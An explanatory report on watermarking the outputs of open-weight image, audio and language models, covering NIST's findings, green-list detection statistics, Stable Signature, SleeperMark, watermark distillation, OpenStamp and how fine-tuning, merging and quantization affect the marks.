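# Watermarking the outputs of open-weight generative models

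## The gap NIST described: watermarks that users can switch off

The output of generative models can pass for human work, and developers and lawmakers have spent several years looking for ways to tell the two apart. One way is an output watermark, a hidden signal in generated text, images or audio that a detector can find. A social media platform could use it to label synthetic pictures, and a newsroom could use it to check where a recording came from. The signal is part of the content itself, so it remains when someone copies the content, while labels stored in a file's metadata often disappear when people share the file.

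*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4), a November 2024 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), surveys these techniques and describes how users can switch watermarks off. Software that runs alongside the model adds most watermarks, which works while the model stays on its developer's servers. But when a model is open-weight, other people can download, run and change its trained parameters, or weights. They also choose the software, so they can leave the watermark out, however well the signal is hidden.

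### How a text watermark works

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model uses its weights to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The generation software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random from them. Most text watermarks act during this draw, which happens in ordinary code outside the weights. They are inference-time watermarks, meaning that software adds them during or after generation.

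The green-list watermark, which Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* traces to work by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, is a simple case. Before each draw, the code feeds the preceding text and a secret key into a hash function. The result looks random, but the same inputs always give the same result. The code uses it to pick out part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as the "green list" for that step. It then adds a fixed boost, written δ, to the score of every green token and draws as usual. If the green tokens together had probability G before the boost, afterwards they have

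G′ = G·e^δ / (G·e^δ + 1 − G).

With G at 0.25 and δ at 2, the green share rises to about 0.71. A reader sees nothing odd, because the green list changes at every step and usually contains some good words. The boost has much less effect when one token is far more likely than the rest. A red token with a probability of 0.99 still has a probability of about 0.93 after the boost, even if every alternative is green. NIST gives the continuation of "1 + 1 =" as an example of such text.

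The detector needs the text, the key and the model's vocabulary, but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens fall on it. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step. Text written without the key would contain about 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. A count of 80 is about 4.9 standard deviations above that average, and a count at least that high would occur by chance in roughly two passages per million.

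The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the passage's length. A 50-token passage with the same 40% share of green tokens is only about 2.4 standard deviations above chance, which is weak evidence if the detector screens thousands of documents.

Newer designs avoid the boost because it biases the model's word choice. Mistral, a French AI company, published one on December 2, 2026. Its software leaves the probabilities unchanged but replaces the random numbers used to pick each word with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding words. Someone with the key can later check whether the words match those numbers. The statistics differ from the green list's, but this is also a sampling procedure, so it marks text only if somebody runs it.

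### Detection rates

A detector's operator must choose a threshold, the number of green tokens at which the detector flags a text. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of marked texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmarked texts that it flags. A lower threshold raises both, so researchers often fix the FPR and report the TPR, as in "TPR at 1% FPR". In the 200-token example, a threshold of about 65 green tokens would give an FPR of around 1%.

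OpenAI published figures of this kind on October 5, 2026, when it announced textGrain, a watermark for text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union, where the AI Act now requires machine-readable marking. It planned to extend the watermark to eligible EU users over the following weeks, and API customers worldwide could switch it on from the first day. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives the main results at a target false positive rate of 1%. On psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was "substantially lower" for subjects such as mathematics, which leave less freedom in wording. When a quarter of the words were changed, detection fell to 17%.

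Those figures are a developer's measurements of its own product, though they are unflattering, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". Mistral reports that its method finds 91–95% of marked 256-token responses at a much stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, outperforming textGrain in the same comparison. Mistral was also testing its own method, and the two sets of figures can't be compared directly because they come from different texts and thresholds.

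If 100 of 1,000 essays came from a watermarked model, a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 80 of those 100, but also 9 of the 900 unmarked essays. About one flag in ten would be wrong, and the detector would miss 20 marked essays. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that even a correct flag doesn't establish who wrote a text or how much a person edited it.

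A missing watermark proves even less, because a detector can fail to find one in text that a model wrote. The passage may be too short, or an editor may have reworked it. It may come from another company's model, which uses a different watermark and key. NIST notes that if every developer has its own scheme, a user has to try a separate detector for each one. The text may also come from a model that somebody ran without a watermark.

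### Who runs the code

OpenAI can enforce its choice because it runs the generation software. ChatGPT users receive finished text and have no access to the step where the software picks each token. Business customers can decide whether to turn the watermark on, but only because OpenAI offers the setting.

Users who download a model's weights run the watermarking step themselves. The standard example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights became public in 2022. Its developers also published a reference script for generating images, which included a safety filter and an invisible watermark to help viewers recognise the images as machine-made. But the script added the watermark to the finished image as a separate operation, and the model worked just as well without it. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) observed that a user could turn the watermark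 off by disabling a single line of source code. Users could also load the weights in other programs, and nothing in the weights made those programs add a watermark.

Removing a watermark from a finished picture or essay has to be done separately for each item, may damage it, and isn't always certain to work. A user who switches the watermark off only has to do so once, and every later output is then generated without it, leaving no trace for even a better detector to find.

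A second difficulty is that publishing the code for a green-list watermark also reveals its key, which the program needs to run. NIST warns that releasing a key publicly could let other people apply the watermark. They could then put it on text the model never produced, and honest users would have less reason to trust a positive result.

Without a watermark, investigators fall back on passive detection, which looks for traces that a generator leaves by accident. According to Fernandez and colleagues, the best passive method they knew of in 2023 caught half of generated images at a false positive rate of about 1%. At that rate, a platform that received a billion images a day would wrongly flag about 10 million of them to catch half of the generated ones. Passive detectors may well have improved since, but the number of false positives at this scale still explains why developers would like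 to add a mark deliberately, with a false positive rate they can calculate in advance.

### What NIST wrote, and what it asked for

NIST deals with the problem in one short paragraph, headed "Preventing watermarks from being added", after much longer passages on removing and forging watermarks. NIST explains that most techniques need extra operations while the model is producing an output, or software that runs afterward. "The watermarking behavior is not built into the model itself," it writes. Anyone with access to the source code that runs the model can therefore disable the watermark by changing that code, typically without any retraining.

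The paragraph ends with the other possibility, a model that has itself learned to watermark. NIST says, more tentatively, that it "may be possible" to remove this behaviour with limited additional training. The agency gives no figures and cites no experiment there, so the sentence is best read as a warning. NIST left others to measure how much training is "limited" and whether the amount differs between images and text.

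Elsewhere NIST lists five properties of content that a covert watermark can alter, including individual pixels, sound frequencies and the probabilities of the next token. For each property, it says the mark is added "during generation", "post-generation" or both. But NIST also cites a method that changes the model itself. Its example of watermarking by machine learning is Stable Signature, which trains the mark into part of an image generator.

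NIST ends its discussion of watermarks with seven topics for further research. One is a way to modify a model's weights so that its outputs carry a watermark intrinsically, with no additional software. A user who downloads a model with such a weight-embedded watermark and runs it with any standard program gets marked text or images, and has no watermarking code to disable. Researchers have since tried to build this property into language models.

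In a footnote to the request, NIST mentions a related technique, "training time watermarking", in which developers alter the training data so that the trained model reproduces the mark in its outputs. NIST says people use this technique mainly to protect intellectual property and that it has significant limitations, but doesn't specify them. Fernandez and colleagues identify one for image generators: each new message requires a new round of training.

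NIST also sets aside model watermarking, a group of methods for identifying a model. An examiner uses them to check whether a set of weights, or a number of outputs, belongs to a known model or a slightly altered copy of it. A company might do this to show that a competitor had copied its work. An output watermark has to be readable from one picture or one page of text, often without access to the model that produced it. NIST acknowledges that the techniques overlap, but it doesn't assess how well any of them identifies a model. Evidence that an owner can still recognise a model after someone has modified it doesn't show that each new output carries a readable mark.

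### Changes to the model and changes to the output

Moving the watermark into the weights closes the gap only if the weights stay roughly as the developer released them, and users of open-weight models change them all the time. Three kinds of change are common:

- Fine-tuning is further training of a released model on new data, for instance to make it better at legal documents or at drawing in a particular style.
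- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one without further training.
- Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model needs less memory and computation.

Most people who fine-tune, merge or quantize a model have no interest in watermarks, but they could still damage one by accident. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to fit new data, and nothing in that process rewards keeping the mark. Merging can dilute marked weights with unmarked ones. Quantization rounds the weights, which might erase a mark that depends on very small differences between them.

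A watermark's durability is how well it survives changes to the model, while its robustness is how well it survives changes to the output, such as cropping an image or paraphrasing a paragraph. The official definitions concern only the output. NIST calls a watermark robust if it withstands ordinary edits and secure if it withstands deliberate tampering. In a study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) defines robustness by a technique's maturity and its "resilience to editing". These definitions are enough for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, since its users have no access to the weights.

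The 17% figure for textGrain after a quarter of the words change measures robustness, as does NIST's finding that repeated machine paraphrasing can push detection down to 20% for texts of about 225 words. Neither number would help a developer who was about to publish a model's weights and wanted to know if the watermark would last. To find out, they would have to fine-tune, merge or quantize the model, generate new output with ordinary code, and measure the true positive rate again at the same false positive rate.

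## Stable Signature: a watermark trained into an image generator

Stable Signature, NIST's example of a watermark trained into a model, dates from March 2023. Fernandez and colleagues at Meta and the French research institute Inria designed it for latent diffusion models, a family of image generators that includes Stable Diffusion. They changed only one part of the generator, the decoder, so the method needs very little compute, but this choice also created its main weakness.

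### Why the decoder

A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels consists of almost 800,000 numbers, which makes it slow to generate directly. Developers therefore first train a pair of networks called an autoencoder. The encoder shrinks an image to a much smaller grid of numbers, called its latent representation, and the decoder turns the grid back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion, the grid is one-eighth as wide and one-eighth as tall as the image.

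A separate network, the diffusion model, produces new grids. It starts from random noise and removes it over perhaps 50 steps, guided by the user's prompt. The decoder then converts the finished grid into a picture.

Every picture passes through the decoder, so a decoder that adds a faint pattern watermarks them all. The decoder also supplies the fine detail, where small changes are hard to see. Developers can retrain it without changing the diffusion model, which takes far more compute to train.

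### Training the watermark

In the first of two stages, the developers train two new networks together on ordinary photographs. One hides a random 48-bit string in an image as a faint pattern, and the other, the extractor, tries to read the string back. The training software may crop, shrink or JPEG-compress the image before passing it to the extractor, so the extractor learns to read damaged copies. This stage takes about a day on eight graphics processors (GPUs). The developers then discard the first network and keep the extractor.

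In a smaller trial with 16-bit strings, training the extractor with simulated damage raised the share of bits it read correctly after heavy JPEG compression from 50%, no better than guessing, to 90%.

In the second stage, the developers choose one fixed 48-bit string, the signature, and fine-tune a copy of the decoder. They compress each training image to its latent representation and restore it twice, once with the original decoder and once with the copy. Training adjusts the copy's weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

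L = L_m + λ·L_i.

The message loss, L_m, is high when the extractor reads the wrong bits from the copy's image. The image loss, L_i, is high when that image differs from the original decoder's version, by a measure modelled on human vision. The weight λ sets the balance between making the mark readable and keeping it invisible.

Fine-tuning the decoder takes 100 steps, uses fewer than 500 images and finishes in about a minute on one GPU. Fernandez and colleagues estimate that training Stable Diffusion cost roughly $600,000. The fine-tuned decoder has the same structure as the original, so existing programs can load it.

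Because each copy takes only a minute to make, a developer can also give each recipient a decoder with a different signature and later trace an image to whoever received that copy. This suits a company that licenses a model to known customers. With a public download, everybody gets the same file, so the signature can only identify the model or its version.

### The bit-matching test

To check an image, the detector runs the extractor and counts how many of the 48 bits match the signature. If the image is unmarked, each bit should match with probability one half, like a coin toss, so about 24 will match on average. The probability of at least τ matches is

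P(M ≥ τ) = Σ C(48, k) / 2⁴⁸, summed over k from τ to 48,

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 48 positions.

If the detector flags an image when at least 41 bits match, it allows up to seven errors. About 88 million of the 281 trillion possible strings differ from the signature in seven places or fewer, so an unmarked image would be flagged with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Lowering the threshold to 40 would raise this probability to about 1.7 in a million, so 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps false positives below one in a million.

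Tracing recipients requires a stricter threshold, because each extra signature gives an unmarked image another chance to match. At the same threshold, the false positive rate is about 1,000 times higher with 1,000 recipients, so the threshold has to rise to 44. Fernandez and colleagues made 1,000 marked copies and extrapolated to 100,000 recipients. They estimated that the test would identify the right recipient for 98% of unedited images but only 40% of images after cropping, brightening and compression, and it never identified the wrong recipient.

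This arithmetic assumes that the extractor's readings of unmarked images behave like coin tosses. At first, one bit came out as 1 about 95% of the time. The researchers added a correction that cut the largest bias to 68%, then checked the formula on 1.4 million ordinary photographs with ten signatures. The measured false positive rate matched the formula almost exactly down to about one in a million, and below that it was slightly lower than predicted.

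### Image quality and editing

The researchers measured the change to each image by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which a higher number means a smaller change. The average was about 30 decibels (dB), equivalent to a typical error of 3% of the full brightness range. This PSNR is rather low for a watermark, but the decoder had learned to concentrate the changes in textured areas rather than smooth backgrounds. Users of the marked model also have no unmarked images to compare with. Watermarking barely changed a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones.

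Developers can trade image quality for robustness by lowering λ. At the highest setting tested, PSNR was 31.4 dB, and the extractor read 85% of the bits correctly after a combination of edits. At the lowest setting, it read 95%, but PSNR fell to 24.6 dB.

With the threshold set for one false positive in a billion, the detector found 99% of unedited images, 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% after a crop, a brightness change and JPEG compression together. Stronger JPEG compression on its own reduced the bit accuracy, the share of bits read correctly, to 88%. That is an average of about 42 matches out of 48, barely above the threshold of 41. If bit errors were independent, the detector would miss roughly one such image in five.

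Stable Signature did less well in a later test by another group. *SleeperMark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and set the detector's false positive rate at one in a million. The detector identified 99.8% of unedited watermarked images, but an average of 72% across eight kinds of edit and only 29% after resizing.

### What happened when the decoder changed

Fernandez and colleagues also tested whether the watermark survives changes to the decoder's weights. Bit accuracy started at 99% and stayed there when they quantized the weights to 8 bits or 4 bits. When they pruned the decoder by setting its least important weights to zero, bit accuracy was 99% with 30% of the weights removed and 95% with 60% removed. Image quality degraded before the watermark did. By the time bit accuracy dropped below 98%, PSNR had fallen below 25 dB with quantization and below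 20 dB with pruning. Below 20 dB, the typical error is at least 10% of the brightness range.

Merging two decoders with different signatures, by averaging them, preserved the bits on which the signatures agreed and made the others random. Two random signatures agree on about 24 bits, so images from the merged decoder would match either one on about 36 bits, too few to pass the test. Copies from a public release share a single signature, so merging them should preserve every bit.

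The researchers then tried to erase the mark by fine-tuning the decoder, and reported that visible flaws appeared before bit accuracy fell very far. But *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) acknowledges that later work removed the watermark with little loss of image quality.

Ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves the mark intact. Meta's announcement of the method, *Stable Signature* (2023), notes that popular techniques such as DreamBooth and ControlNet change the diffusion model but not the decoder. DreamBooth teaches a model a particular subject, such as the user's dog, and ControlNet lets users guide a picture with extra inputs, such as a sketch. Meta gave no measurements for this claim, but it follows from the design, since the mark is trained into the decoder.

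The same separation makes the watermark easy to lose. The diffusion model isn't trained to carry the mark, so it produces ordinary latent grids that any compatible decoder can turn into a picture. Using an unmarked decoder removes the watermark from the output, however well the signature had survived quantization. Compatible decoders weren't rare even in 2023, since the original experiments used a public autoencoder that other open generators also used.

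### Moving the mark into the generator

This problem is worse for audio, because sound decoders take little compute to train and people often swap them. *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a way to watermark the part of the generator that comes before the decoder. The researchers worked with MusicGen, a music generator in which a language model predicts a sequence of audio tokens and a decoder turns them into sound.

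Their method watermarks the training data. They first trained a network to add an inaudible mark to recordings, along with a detector, and made sure the mark survived conversion into tokens. They then marked 20,000 hours of licensed music and trained MusicGen on it from scratch. The model reproduced the mark in new music, and the detector found the mark in 98.6% of clips at a false positive rate of 0.02%. Listeners rated music from the marked and unmarked models about equally. The mark carries no message, so the detector can only determine whether it is present.

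Changing the decoder did little harm. One alternative had a detection rate of 98.0% and a false positive rate of 0.04%. Another had a detection rate of 95.1%, though its false positive rate was higher, at 4.3%.

Fine-tuning did much more damage. The researchers trained the smaller model further on a similar amount of unmarked music, for a tenth as long as the original training. They tried several learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. The table shows detection at a false positive rate of 0.1% and the measured distance between the generated music and a reference collection.

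| Model | Marked clips detected | Distance from reference music |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 98.3% | 2.07 |
| Lowest learning rate | 76.5% | 2.91 |
| 2.5 times higher | 45.6% | 3.15 |
| 10 times higher | 7.9% | 3.34 |
| 25 times higher | 1.9% | 3.74 |
| New model trained on the unmarked music | not applicable | 3.84 |

The paper's abstract reports detection above 75% after fine-tuning, but this is true only of the lightest setting. San Roman and colleagues argue that heavier fine-tuning defeats its purpose because the resulting model is hardly better than one trained from scratch. Their argument is convincing for the 25-fold row but less so for the 10-fold row, where the model kept some of its advantage and almost none of its watermark. The distance also partly reflects a change in musical style, which a user may want. However, these tests involved a lot of additional training,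 and someone who adapts a model to a few albums may do less damage to the watermark.

The method's other drawback is that it requires training from scratch, so a developer can't add the mark to a finished model. Other work on marked training music instead aims to detect whether a company used recordings without permission. Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models*, found that even some inaudible marks noticeably shift a model's output. *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models* (2024) showed that something as simple as a faint echo can pass from training recordings into generated sound.

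*Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, 2026) presents DistSeal, a newer image-watermarking method from Meta that avoids training from scratch. It can put a 64-bit message in either the decoder or the generator that feeds it. To mark the generator, the researchers add the message to the latent grids of the training images and continue training an existing model on them. The model learns to produce marked grids, which an ordinary decoder turns into marked pictures.

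In one diffusion model, the generator version averaged 94.8% bit accuracy across a range of image edits, compared with 96.8% for the decoder version, but produced slightly better images. Rebuffi and colleagues describe a trade-off in durability. The decoder's mark is unaffected by changes to the generator but disappears if someone replaces the decoder. The generator's mark survives changes to the decoder but tends to disappear during fine-tuning with LoRA, a popular, low-compute technique that trains a small set of added weights.

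### Surviving fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues measured how quickly such forgetting can happen. They marked Stable Diffusion 1.4 with AquaLoRA, an earlier method that trains the diffusion model to embed a message in every image, and with their own method, SleeperMark. They then fine-tuned the marked models for ordinary purposes, using LoRA for a cartoon style, DreamBooth for particular subjects, and ControlNet for extra controls. The detection rates below were measured at a false positive rate of one in a million.

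| Fine-tuning | Steps | AquaLoRA | SleeperMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| LoRA | 200 | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| LoRA | 2,000 | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| DreamBooth | 200 | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| DreamBooth | 1,000 | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| ControlNet | 50 | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| ControlNet | 20,000 | 0.0% | 95.5% |

A small amount of training removed AquaLoRA's watermark, even though the training was not meant to remove it. DistSeal works differently, and its watermark may fade more slowly.

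SleeperMark's watermark survives fine-tuning because it depends on a secret phrase. The diffusion model is trained on each prompt with and without the phrase, and learns to hide a 48-bit message only when the phrase is present. The phrase is a rare combination of characters, so new training data is unlikely to contain it, and fine-tuning mostly leaves the learned response unchanged.

SleeperMark is therefore a model watermark, not an output watermark. It is meant to protect intellectual property. *RoMa* (Xie, Min and colleagues, 2025) has the same purpose and also names fine-tuning as a common weakness of earlier schemes. An owner who suspects that an online service is running a copy of the model can submit prompts with the phrase and check the results. A social media platform has only the finished picture, which contains no message because its creator had no reason to type the phrase.

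## Language models whose weights watermark their own text

A language model has no separate decoder like the one that carries Stable Signature's mark. To make it watermark its own text, developers have to change the weights that determine the next word. They can train the model to imitate a watermark or edit some of the weights directly. Most of the resulting marks survive quantization, but fine-tuning can weaken all of them.

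### Learning to imitate a watermark

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced watermark distillation, which trains one copy of a model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher runs with an inference-time watermark, such as the green list, and the student learns to produce the same probabilities without the watermarking code.

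Both copies started as Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters. At each position in a collection of ordinary web text, the watermarking code adjusted the teacher's probabilities, and training moved the student's probabilities towards them. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

L = Σ q(t)·log(q(t)/p(t)), summed over all tokens t,

where q(t) is the teacher's adjusted probability for token t and p(t) is the student's. The loss is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. Training took 5,000 steps and about 160 million tokens. A developer can then release the student alone and keep using the original detector.

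The student learns some watermarks much better than others, probably because it has to memorise the green lists. With a single list for all positions, its mark was as strong as the teacher's. If the list depends on the previous token, there are 32,000 lists, one for each token in Llama 2's vocabulary. The median 200-token passage from the student had a p-value of 7 in a billion, which is the chance that unmarked text would look at least as green. This is strong evidence of a watermark, though the teacher's mark was stronger. If the list depends on the previous two tokens, there are about a billion possible lists, and the median p-value was 0.1, which is very weak evidence. Training for five times as long reduced it to 0.012.

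The watermark also made the text less natural. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, rose from 11.8 to 17.6 with the previous-token lists. The teacher's watermarked text scored 16.5, so most of the increase came from the watermark rather than the distillation.

In a second version, the student trains on passages that the teacher has written, so it needs only the teacher's output. This also lets outsiders copy a company's watermark. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this by teaching a cautious chat model's watermark to a less cautious model, which gave harmful answers to 71% of a set of toxic questions. The cautious model had answered none of them harmfully, but many of the other model's answers carried its watermark. The researchers concluded that a watermark can help show that a machine wrote a text but shouldn't be used to blame a particular model.

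The student lost its watermark when they trained it further on ordinary web text. They left this problem to later work and suggested using the method for chat models, which users have less reason to fine-tune.

### Random changes to the last layer

Christ, Gunn and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), added a watermark without any training. A model's last layer computes a score for each token, and it can include a bias, a fixed number added to a token's score in every context. Their method adds a random number to each bias, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε. Tokens with positive random numbers then appear slightly more often.

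The list of random numbers is the secret key. To check a text, the detector adds up the numbers for the distinct tokens in it. The total should be near zero for ordinary text and clearly positive for watermarked text. In tests on OPT-1.3B, an older open-weight model, the detector found the watermark in at least 80% of responses of about 300 tokens when ε was 0.5 or more.

The researchers also proved that, under certain assumptions, the mark is hard to remove. Adding it moves the biases a distance of about ε√n, where n is the size of the vocabulary. Someone who doesn't know the direction of that move has to guess how to reverse it, and with tens of thousands of biases, almost every guess is nearly at right angles to the correct direction. The proof shows that removing the mark would require a change almost √n times as large as the one that added it, which would ruin the text.

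The proof assumes that this person knows only that the original biases follow a normal distribution centred on the released ones. It also assumes that the person changes only those biases, and that the text contains enough distinct tokens and leaves enough freedom in wording. Fine-tuning doesn't fit these assumptions, because it usually changes other weights and the training text contains information about how people write without the watermark. Christ and colleagues acknowledge that no watermark can withstand someone who knows enough to train a good model of their own.

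The guarantee is also weak for short texts. The proven upper bound on the chance of missing a marked text is exp(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. With ε = 0.3 and T = 100, this bound is about 44%, and most of the test responses contained fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

*OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that Llama, Qwen, Mistral and most other open-weight models have no bias in the last layer. A developer would have to add one, and an extra component is easy to notice.

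### What ordinary changes do to a mark

By 2025, there were several ways to put a text watermark in a model's weights but no common test of whether the watermark survived changes to the model. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. To choose which changes to test, they looked at how users modify models, using published research and popular models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. They chose quantization, merging, fine-tuning and pruning.

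They watermarked Llama 2 7B in several ways, modified the watermarked models, and generated 100 passages of 200 tokens from each version. The table shows the share of passages detected at a false positive rate of 5%. GaussMark, a method by Block and colleagues, adds random noise to the model's existing weights. "Full" fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, unlike LoRA.

| Change to the model | Distilled green list | Christ and colleagues | GaussMark |
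|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Half of the weights pruned | 98–100% | not tested | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| LoRA on maths, 2,500 steps | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 51% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |

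With only 100 passages per version, differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Gloaguen and colleagues chose a 5% false positive rate because the watermarks were still so weak, though they consider that rate too high for most practical uses.

Quantization and pruning do little damage to the watermark because they are designed to keep the model's behaviour close to the original, and that behaviour includes the watermark. Merging with an unmarked model moves the weights part of the way back to their values before watermarking.

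Fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next token in new text. People wrote that text without the secret key, so it contains fewer green tokens than a marked model predicts. The model therefore gives red tokens too little probability, and training corrects this like any other prediction error. Xue and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning a marked model on two kinds of text. Detection collapsed after training on ordinary text but held up after training on text with the same watermark.

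This also explains why training on maths did less damage than training on web text. The researchers tested all the models in the table on news passages, and maths problems contain little information about news writing. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested the maths models on maths answers instead, none of the marks lasted. This test is more realistic, since someone who fine-tunes a model for maths will mostly use it for maths.

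Distilling a watermark on more tokens helps it survive fine-tuning, up to a point. In an experiment with GPT-2, a much smaller model, the researchers distilled the green list using about 9 billion tokens, far more than usual. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, detection at a 1% false positive rate was 63%, compared with 47% after ordinary distillation. On maths, it was 81% compared with 48%. But the benefit levelled off well before 9 billion tokens, and training on that many tokens would be expensive for a large model.

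### OpenStamp

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, also edit the last layer, but their watermark changes with the context and doesn't need a bias. Before choosing a token, a model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state h. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix U to get a score for every token. OpenStamp replaces U with U + ΔW, so the scores become

(U + ΔW)h = Uh + ΔWh.

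The first term is the ordinary score, and the second is the watermark's boost. The offset is the product of three matrices, ΔW = GSP, which act on the hidden state from right to left:

- P rearranges the hidden state so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers trained it on 1.5 million examples to match the output of a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences.
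- S uses the result to choose among a fixed set of green lists. They sorted the training examples into clusters, one for each list, and fitted S to predict the cluster.
- G contains the green lists, one in each column. A secret key determines which tokens are on each list. Their entries equal the boost δ, and all other entries are zero.

S blends the lists by weight. If one list has a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, a token on only the first list gets a boost of 0.8δ, and a token on both gets the full δ. Before release, the developer multiplies the three matrices together and adds the product to U, so the published model has the same structure as the original.

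Counting green tokens would miss some of the signal in these blends. The detector instead runs the text through the model and compares the probabilities from the marked and original last layers:

score = (1/T) Σ log(p_marked(x_t) / p_original(x_t)),

where T is the number of tokens and x_t is the token at position t. A score of 0.1 means that the marked model gave each token about 10% more probability than the original did, on average. The detector flags the text if the score is above a threshold, and it doesn't need the user's prompt.

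Bakshi and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B with 200-token passages and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector found 99.8% of passages before quantization and 100% after it, at both 8 and 4 bits. After another language model paraphrased the passages, the detector found 91%, compared with 72% for the method of Christ and colleagues and 60% for the distilled green list. Without P, OpenStamp's detection rate on paraphrased passages fell to 76%, so grouping passages by meaning seems to help.

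They also fine-tuned the marked models on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers used to train models to respond to requests. The table shows detection at a 1% false positive rate for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

| Method | Llama, news text | Llama, instruction answers | Mistral, news text | Mistral, instruction answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | 95% | 9% | 60% | 22% |
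| Christ and colleagues | 97% | 71% | 94% | 59% |
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% | 100% | 45% |

Instruction tuning barely weakened OpenStamp's mark on news text, but the detector missed three in ten of Llama's instruction answers, the kind of text a chatbot produces. That result is far better than the distilled mark's, but the method of Christ and colleagues did equally well on Llama and better on Mistral. OpenStamp's advantage over that method is on paraphrased text and computer code.

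The developer also has to keep the original U private, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the watermark. OpenStamp is therefore unsuitable for models whose original weights are already public, including the Llama and Mistral models in these tests. A developer would have to add the watermark before a model's first release and then run the detector as an online service.

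The score also lacks a calibrated p-value. Unlike a green-list count, the score has a typical value on unmarked text that depends on where the text comes from. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of news articles might wrongly flag a higher or lower percentage of student essays, so an operator would have to measure the false positive rate separately for each kind of text.

### Preparing a watermark for merging

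Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. People often merge models to combine their skills, or to recover general abilities that a model lost during fine-tuning. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (July 2026), Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues presented a form of distillation designed to help the watermark survive merging.

Ordinary distillation compares the student with the watermarked teacher. Merge-adversarial training first mixes the student's weights, θ, with the unmarked original's, θ₀:

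θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀.

The training software picks a new α between 0.1 and 1 at each step. It computes the distillation loss for the mixture θ_M but adjusts only θ. The student therefore has to learn weights that still produce the watermark after mixing. The method took 48 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for ordinary distillation.

The researchers marked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both methods, then fine-tuned one copy on German and another on maths. They merged the two copies in equal parts using SLERP, a common method that moves between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line. The table shows detection at a 1% false positive rate for three kinds of text.

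| Model | Training method | English | German | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked model | Ordinary distillation | 98.7% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| Marked model | Merge-adversarial | 98.0% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Fine-tuned on German | Ordinary distillation | 35.4% | 14.0% | 25.0% |
| Fine-tuned on German | Merge-adversarial | 33.8% | 17.1% | 28.5% |
| Fine-tuned on maths | Ordinary distillation | 34.9% | 41.4% | 21.4% |
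| Fine-tuned on maths | Merge-adversarial | 36.1% | 39.8% | 24.4% |
| The two merged | Ordinary distillation | 34.8% | 21.6% | 8.3% |
| The two merged | Merge-adversarial | 47.0% | 70.4% | 53.0% |

In tests with SLERP, the new method raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points and a maximum of 51. The merged model's watermark was stronger than either fine-tuned copy's. One likely reason is that the two copies had moved away from the watermarked model in different directions, so averaging them undid part of each move.

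The new method also helped preserve two watermarks that alter the random draw instead of boosting green tokens. The researchers distilled each watermark into a model, then merged that model in equal parts with the unmarked original. After merging, detection fell from almost 90% to about 7% for one watermark and 2% for the other with ordinary distillation, but stayed near 88% for both with the new method. The gains were smaller on Qwen 2.5 3B, where 45% of green-list passages remained detectable after an equal merge, compared with 27% under ordinary distillation.

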